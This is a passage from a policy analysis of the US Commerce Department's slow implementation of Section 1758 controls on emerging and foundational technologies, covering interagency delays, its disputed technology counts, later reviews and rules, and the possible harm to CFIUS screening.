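Communications Daily reported in November 2019 that a slow interagency review was causing part of the delay, and that BIS officials were growing frustrated with it. A Republican House aide described tension between Commerce and State over how far the controls should go. Chris Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary then working for IBM, thought there was "a lot of interagency disagreement". A Commerce spokesperson said only that the agencies "continue to review the information we received", ten months after the comment period closed.

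The following month, Export Compliance Daily also partly attributed the delay to a lengthy interagency review. The other departments also helped research the technologies through BIS's interagency "sprint groups."

Technical staff were scarce. Padilla doubted that the administration employed many experts on quantum computers. Hirschhorn described BIS as "one deep," meaning that if the engineer who reviews machine tools breaks a leg, the bureau cannot ask a chemist to take over for three weeks. He put the bureau's budget at around $114 million and thought it needed at least $130 million.

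Much of BIS's work in 2018 was unrelated to emerging technologies. President Trump had imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium that March, and BIS had to decide which companies could have exemptions for particular products. Ashooh told the Senate subcommittee in September 2018 that BIS had received almost 40,000 requests and was still considering about 28,000 of them. The number of foreign investment cases was growing too. A BIS analyst handled about 17 CFIUS cases a year at the start of the decade and 30 by 2017. Ashooh had asked for four more people for those cases, but the request predated FIRRMA. He said only that BIS was re-examining its staffing needs for ECRA's "significant new responsibilities".

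These figures show that the bureau was overstretched, but not that the tariff work took anyone away from emerging technologies. BIS hired 15 contractors to help with the exemptions and borrowed staff from another part of Commerce, and no witness said its engineers had changed jobs. Hirschhorn had also heard that the government shutdown at the start of 2019 substantially delayed both technology notices. But the shutdown lasted 35 days, and the foundational notice came out more than a year and a half after it ended.

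Ashooh had described the clearance process to Congress in March 2018, sixteen months before he promised proposed rules within weeks, so he already knew that the departments had to agree. He also chaired the committee where they were supposed to settle such disputes. Some of the waiting took place inside Commerce. The internal document that Reuters described in December 2019 showed two drafts going to the department's own policy office the month before. Nobody has published a record of which department held which draft, or for how long, so it is impossible to say how much of the delay each one caused.

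Even so, this defence excuses Ashooh more than it excuses the administration. As an assistant secretary, he could not force the Pentagon or the State Department to agree. But Wilbur Ross, to whom Cotton and Schumer had written, sat in the cabinet with their heads and could take a dispute to the President.

### How many technologies had BIS controlled?

Commerce also argued that it had already done a good deal. Hirschhorn made a similar argument when he said the government had been controlling emerging technologies "for decades". In April 2020 a department spokesperson counted six controlled emerging technologies. That October the department's total was 37. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* quotes Ross as putting it at "more than three dozen". The department listed the items, so readers can reconstruct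 the count from the rules.

| Rule | Technologies counted | Of which chemical or biological | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| January 2020 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| June 2020 | 25 | 25 | 31 |
| October 2020 | 6 | 0 | 37 |

Commerce's total of 37 adds up, but a single rule accounts for 25 of those technologies, or 68 per cent. The rule covered 24 individual chemicals used to make chemical weapons and the cultivation chamber, all among the 31 technologies BIS added between April and October. If Commerce had counted the chemicals as one group, its total would have been 14.

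The 24 chemicals do not belong to any of the 14 categories in the 2018 notice. The chamber, a vessel for growing cells or microbes, is harder to classify. BIS listed biotechnology as a category, but according to a summary on JD Supra, its examples were nanobiology, synthetic biology, genetic engineering and neurotechnology, and the chamber does not obviously fit any of them.

That leaves 12 technologies. Four fit the 2018 categories well: the geospatial software, a machine tool that combines 3D printing with conventional cutting, and two technologies for making advanced chips. Three more could fit on a generous reading: post-quantum cryptography, tools for extracting data from devices, and tools for monitoring communications. The remaining five, which include underwater listening devices and suborbital spacecraft, don't clearly fit any of the categories.

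Commerce was entitled to count all 37 as emerging technologies. Section 1758 does not confine BIS to the categories it chose in 2018, and nerve agent precursors are a security concern. But the total is poor evidence of progress in AI, robotics or the other fields on which BIS had asked the public for advice. Ashooh was in office for 31 of the 37. Excluding the chemicals and the chamber leaves six from his tenure, the same number the spokesperson gave in April.

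Some of those six probably owed little to the new law. Akin Gump thought other governments had almost certainly been considering the five items in the May 2019 rule before ECRA passed. BIS also issued that rule in final form, although the firm read Section 1758 as requiring a proposed rule and public comment first. Hirschhorn agreed that, strictly speaking, these controls fell outside ECRA's new procedure, and he suspected that later controls on emerging technologies would be similar. But Congress had passed Section 1758 because it wanted more than the old system was producing, and only one of the 37 controls, the one on geospatial software, was unilateral.

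The count leaves out licence requirements that BIS imposed by letter. BIS can write to a company to require a licence for a particular transaction, even if the product is on no control list. In December 2019 Export Compliance Daily reported Borman saying that BIS had been using this power more often, recently for a "very advanced" AI export to a country of concern. Such letters let officials act quickly without first defining a whole technology. But outsiders cannot tell how many BIS sent. A letter to one company also does not add the technology to the Commerce Control List, so on its own it would have done little to help CFIUS.

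## What later reviews and later rules show

The USCC published the first detailed review of BIS's work under Section 1758 on 1 June 2021, almost a year after Ashooh left. Rafaelof wrote in this staff paper that Commerce had "to date, failed to carry out its responsibilities". The commissioners did not necessarily endorse her views, according to the paper's disclaimer, but senators and commissioners made the same complaint over the next few months.

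### Whether multilateral controls counted

Rafaelof judged Commerce by whether it had finished the two lists. She recorded "partial implementation" for emerging technologies, based on the chemical and biological rule of June 2020, and also mentioned the geospatial software. But she did not mention the Wassenaar rules of May 2019 and October 2020 in her text or notes.

That omission is serious because only 12 of the 37 items in Commerce's count were not chemical or biological, and the two missing rules account for 11 of those 12, including the 3D printing and chipmaking technologies that fitted BIS's 2018 categories well. Rafaelof also contradicted herself by calling the June 2020 items the "first set" of emerging technologies but later writing that BIS had yet to create its first emerging technology control.

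Her paper therefore understates what BIS had done about emerging technologies. The omission does not affect her finding on foundational technologies, because BIS had still not controlled any.

Her evidence about outside experts is stronger. In June 2018 BIS assigned one of its advisory committees to look for technologies that might develop over the next five to ten years. It began recruiting members that August, and the Secretary of Commerce chose 19 people from industry and universities. The committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, 21 months after ECRA passed. Under Section 1758, it should meet at least every 120 days, so it could have met five times by then.

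Rafaelof also found that the assistant secretary for export administration had never commissioned a report from the committee on emerging and foundational technologies. She did not name Ashooh, who had held that post. He was in it for only about two of the thirteen months between the committee's first meeting and her paper, so the missing report is weak evidence about his performance. The committee's late start is stronger evidence, because the whole delay fell within his tenure.

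Commerce did not directly address the lack of a list. It told Reuters that it had published four rules on emerging technologies and that more were pending (Freifeld, 2021). Eric Hirschhorn, the former BIS head, called the criticism unfair. He said BIS was already controlling emerging technologies as far as the need for precision allowed, and that foundational technologies were "by definition, widely available outside the United States".

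Section 1758 contains no such definition. It requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, which would be unnecessary if every foundational technology were widely available abroad. Hirschhorn's reason for caution about individual items was good, but it does not explain why BIS had controlled none.

Two weeks after the paper appeared, ten Republican senators, including Tom Cotton, Marco Rubio and FIRRMA's author, John Cornyn, wrote to Gina Raimondo, President Biden's Commerce Secretary (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Colleagues Call on Department of Commerce to Implement Export Control Laws*, 2021). They acknowledged that BIS had controlled some emerging technologies but complained that it had left out many of the 45 examples in its 2018 notice. They warned that Congress might move this work and other export control powers to another department.

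The 45 examples were a poor standard for judging BIS, since it had offered them as areas to examine, and Rafaelof accepted that some might not need controls. The senators were right that BIS had not even proposed a list of foundational technologies. Their letter, like the 2019 letter to Wilbur Ross, did not mention Ashooh.

The USCC questioned BIS's acting head, Jeremy Pelter, on 8 September 2021. By then BIS had issued around 40 controls on emerging technologies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Can Look to Speed Up Emerging, Foundational Tech Effort*. Commissioner Michael Wessel called the bureau's multilateral strategy "exceptionally slow". Another commissioner, Derek Scissors, asked how many more years Congress would have to wait for action on foundational technologies. "It's been three years, and we've done almost nothing," he said.

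Pelter told them he took the criticism "to heart" and would look for ways to speed up without giving up on multilateral controls. He said BIS was preparing proposals on foundational technologies for the multilateral groups, but gave no date. He did not think anyone could say how many technologies BIS should control, or "at what pace".

Kevin Wolf, Ashooh's predecessor, testified the same afternoon. He had defended BIS's caution before, and he again asked Congress to be patient. But he wrote in his testimony that Congress had clearly added Section 1758 to reach technologies that "were not controlled by the traditional regime process". On that reading, a control that would have come through the Wassenaar Arrangement anyway did little of what Congress wanted. Wolf left it to officials to explain whether they had met their obligation.

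In *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), BIS argued that the four technologies qualified under Section 1758 because they were essential to national security and because the departments had identified them through a regular interagency process that drew on several sources, including other Wassenaar members.

BIS has a reasonable case under the text of the law, since nothing in Section 1758 excludes a technology because other governments have also agreed to control it. Its case on public comment is weaker. Three months earlier, BIS had written that Section 1758 required a notice and comment period, yet it now invited comments on only one of the four technologies and put the controls on the other three into force at once. BIS could have argued that the 2018 notice had already given the public a chance to comment, but that notice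 covered broad categories, not these specific controls.

### One label instead of two

In May 2022 BIS stopped trying to separate emerging technologies from foundational ones. It announced the change in a proposal to control four marine toxins, and said it would call anything it identified in future a "Section 1758 technology".

The toxins, for example, occur in nature, so BIS could have called them foundational. But new methods had made them easier to produce and purify, so they also seemed like an emerging technology. A manufacturing technique could also be in production at one company and still in development at its competitors. BIS wrote that sorting technologies into emerging and foundational had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls". It expected a single label to make interagency review more efficient and bring controls into force sooner.

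The change did not affect which investments CFIUS could review, because CFIUS treats both kinds as critical technologies. BIS had marked some entries on the Commerce Control List as "emerging technologies" to alert companies to the CFIUS filing rules, according to a summary on JD Supra, but the label was no longer necessary.

Michael McCaul, the House Republican who had described the 2018 law as a compromise over joint ventures, called the new label a "blatant attempt" by BIS to avoid its responsibility. He accused the bureau of trying to "obscure oversight", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His criticism had merit, because when BIS used two labels, anyone could see that its total for foundational technologies was zero, and with one label they no longer could. That August, BIS (2022) said the change "maximizes BIS's flexibility and effectiveness".

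But BIS's explanation is also an admission, and the clearest official evidence, that the bureau caused some of its own delay. ECRA had never required BIS to treat the two kinds of technology differently, but in 2018, during Ashooh's time, BIS planned separate notices for them. It then spent much of the next two years preparing the second one. BIS did not estimate how much time it had lost, and Ashooh's part in the decision is unknown.

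### What happened to the six draft rules

The internal document that Alper described in December 2019 makes it possible to track particular controls after Ashooh left. It listed five draft rules, and a source told Reuters about a sixth, on artificial intelligence.

| Draft in December 2019 | Control that followed | Date issued | Route | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI imagery software | Software for analysing geospatial imagery | 6 January 2020 | Unilateral | 3 weeks |
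| Nerve-agent precursors | 24 precursor chemicals | 17 June 2020 | Australia Group | 6 months |
| Single-use chambers | Single-use cultivation chambers | 17 June 2020 | Australia Group | 6 months |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Chip design software | 15 August 2022 | Wassenaar Arrangement | 2 years 8 months |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Technology for developing and making the chips | 6 September 2024 | Partner countries, outside the multilateral groups | 4 years 9 months |
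| Quantum refrigerators | Probably part of the controls on quantum computers and components | 6 September 2024 | Partner countries, outside the multilateral groups | 4 years 9 months |
| 3D printing for explosives | Unclear | – | – | – |

The 3D printing draft is hard to link to a later rule. BIS controlled some additive manufacturing equipment in October 2020 and more in September 2024, but neither control obviously matches the draft, which was about explosives.

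Three of the six drafts became controls while Ashooh was in office. The controls on chemicals and chambers came a year earlier than readers of Alper's article would have expected. They were easy to adopt because the Australia Group exists to control such items. BIS was able to control the AI software quickly because it acted alone.

The transistor draft met much more difficulty. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate, which switches the current on and off, completely surrounds the channel the current flows through. This gives better control at very small sizes, and BIS considered the design key to making chips at 3 nanometres and below. Such chips would be useful in military satellites.

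The pandemic disrupted several Wassenaar activities in 2020, Pelter told the USCC. The group agreed in December 2021 to control software specially designed for laying out these chips, and BIS issued its rule eight months later. Even then, BIS wrote that it could be difficult to tell which design software was "specially designed" for the purpose, which supports Hirschhorn's point about the need for precision. BIS asked companies which features mattered and delayed the control for another 60 days.

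BIS controlled the technology for developing and making the chips two years later, in a September 2024 rule that covered semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items. This time it imposed the controls before any multilateral group had adopted them. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the Wassenaar Arrangement was struggling to agree on some proposals because Russia, still a member, could veto them. BIS had instead worked out matching controls with individual governments, and Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain were among those that had announced theirs.

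The rule let exporters ship the items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Companies could also keep sharing quantum technology with foreign employees in the United States, subject to annual reports, because the field depends on scarce foreign expertise. BIS (2024) cited Section 1758 as requiring it to seek agreement in the multilateral groups afterwards. Under this approach, BIS no longer had to wait for every Wassenaar member to agree before acting.

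Wolf had recommended much the same thing in 2021, and Ashooh did so in January 2024. BIS might have tried it earlier, but it would have taken time. Wolf explained that most allies' laws let them control only items linked to weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and related technology. The United States would first have to persuade those allies to widen their legal powers.

These dates make it hard to attribute most of the delay to Ashooh. The chip design rule came out 25 months after he left, and the quantum rule more than four years after, under a different president. His successors faced the same difficulties with other governments and technical definitions.

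Some of the later delay may still have begun under Ashooh. On 5 December 2019, the transistor draft was still waiting for comments from other agencies, too late for that month's Wassenaar meeting. BIS was also behind on its proposals for 2020. If BIS had moved faster in 2019, the Wassenaar group might have considered the transistors before the pandemic, though it might not have agreed to control them.

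Wolf suggested that a deeper cause was the lack of a clear goal. When officials want to stop the spread of missiles, he explained, experts can work out which parts and software a missile needs, but nobody had set an equally clear goal for controls meant to address China's wider use of commercial technology. He said neither Congress nor the Trump administration had defined "national security" for this purpose, and he doubted that the Biden administration had either. On his account, BIS was trying to choose technologies without that definition, which an assistant secretary could not settle alone. He wanted the National Security Council or a cabinet member to announce one.

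Staffing did not improve much either. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that BIS's funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 financial years. The growth in staff went mainly to enforcement and a new office for technology supply chains, while Export Administration, the part Ashooh had run, went from 217 funded posts to 218. BIS had drawn up a staffing plan for 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. In February 2020, 18 months after the law passed and while Ashooh was still there, BIS asked for only five more people to work on emerging and foundational technologies, although Congress considered the task important.

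GAO noted concern about the pace of the Section 1758 work but did not judge the pace itself. According to BIS's own account in an appendix, a steering committee with members from Defense, Energy and State leads the work. The advisory committee that had taken 21 months to hold its first meeting was now meeting about every three months. BIS had sent Congress ten reports on Section 1758 since 2018, though about thirteen would have been due at one every 180 days.

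### Whether the delay did harm

Rafaelof's largest figure for what CFIUS might have missed is just over $17 billion, which she gave as foreign investment in US AI start-ups between 2019 and 2020. She cited *From China to San Francisco* (Kagan, Gelles and Arnold, 2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Their findings include no such total. They found that 31 per cent of investors in US AI start-ups were foreign, and that those start-ups had raised $55 billion altogether. Rafaelof's figure may have come from multiplying the two, which gives $17.05 billion. If so, it is unreliable, because foreign investors' share of the money could be much larger or smaller than 31 per cent. The $55 billion also covers more than two years. The investments go back to 1998, although most date from 2017 or later.

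The study's figures on Chinese investors are more useful. Kagan and colleagues counted 6,627 funding rounds for 3,029 AI start-ups, and 328 of the rounds included an investor from mainland China or Hong Kong. Those 328 rounds raised $7 billion, including money from other investors.

Even this does not show how many deals a list would have caught. The start-up would have needed a technology on the list, and a minority stake would also have had to pass CFIUS's other tests. BIS's one AI control by then covered a narrow type of mapping software, and a list of controls that narrow would have missed most AI companies. Rafaelof herself wrote that it was "unclear how many transactions CFIUS should have reviewed".

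CFIUS could also act without a list in some cases. In May 2020 it stopped Ekso Bionics, a California maker of robotic exoskeletons, from taking part in a joint venture with Chinese investors. US agencies worried that the suits might have military uses. Robotics was one of BIS's 2018 categories, but BIS had issued no rule covering them.

CFIUS stopped the Ekso venture even though it was in China and Congress had meant export controls to deal with joint ventures abroad. That weakens the claim that CFIUS was helpless without BIS. But CFIUS can stop only the deals it knows about, and the Ekso case doesn't show how many it missed. A BIS list of emerging technologies would have required some companies to notify CFIUS of deals it might otherwise never have heard about.

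The harm from exports is even harder to measure. Rafaelof wrote that the delay had allowed "unfettered" exports of technologies that BIS might later control, but she gave no figures. Her best example was surveillance. BIS had named face and voice recognition in its 2018 notice, but by June 2021 it still had no control on newer surveillance software, despite concern that such software was being used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. BIS had put several surveillance companies on its Entity List, which restricts what US suppliers can sell to them. Commerce and Pelter both cited such measures in the bureau's defence. These measures can stop sales to a company BIS already suspects, but a control on the software would have applied to other buyers too.

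Rafaelof also thought uncertainty might be deterring legitimate investors. Foreign direct investment in the United States fell by 37.7 per cent in 2019, but it was also falling worldwide, and she did not blame the missing lists for the whole decline.

The delay may have done little harm in the case of AI software. In *AI Export Controls*, a student article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Cremean (2025) agrees that the United States was slow to put AI on its control lists. But she argues that many controls on AI software would not have worked, because anyone can download open-source models and a few lines of stolen code can contain an important advance. She thinks this is why agencies imposed so few.

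BIS concentrated on hardware instead, as Ben Buchanan had advised the Senate in 2019. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, to slow China's progress in AI. It issued a rule on AI models in January 2025, more than six years after asking the public about AI. The rule covered only certain closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters.
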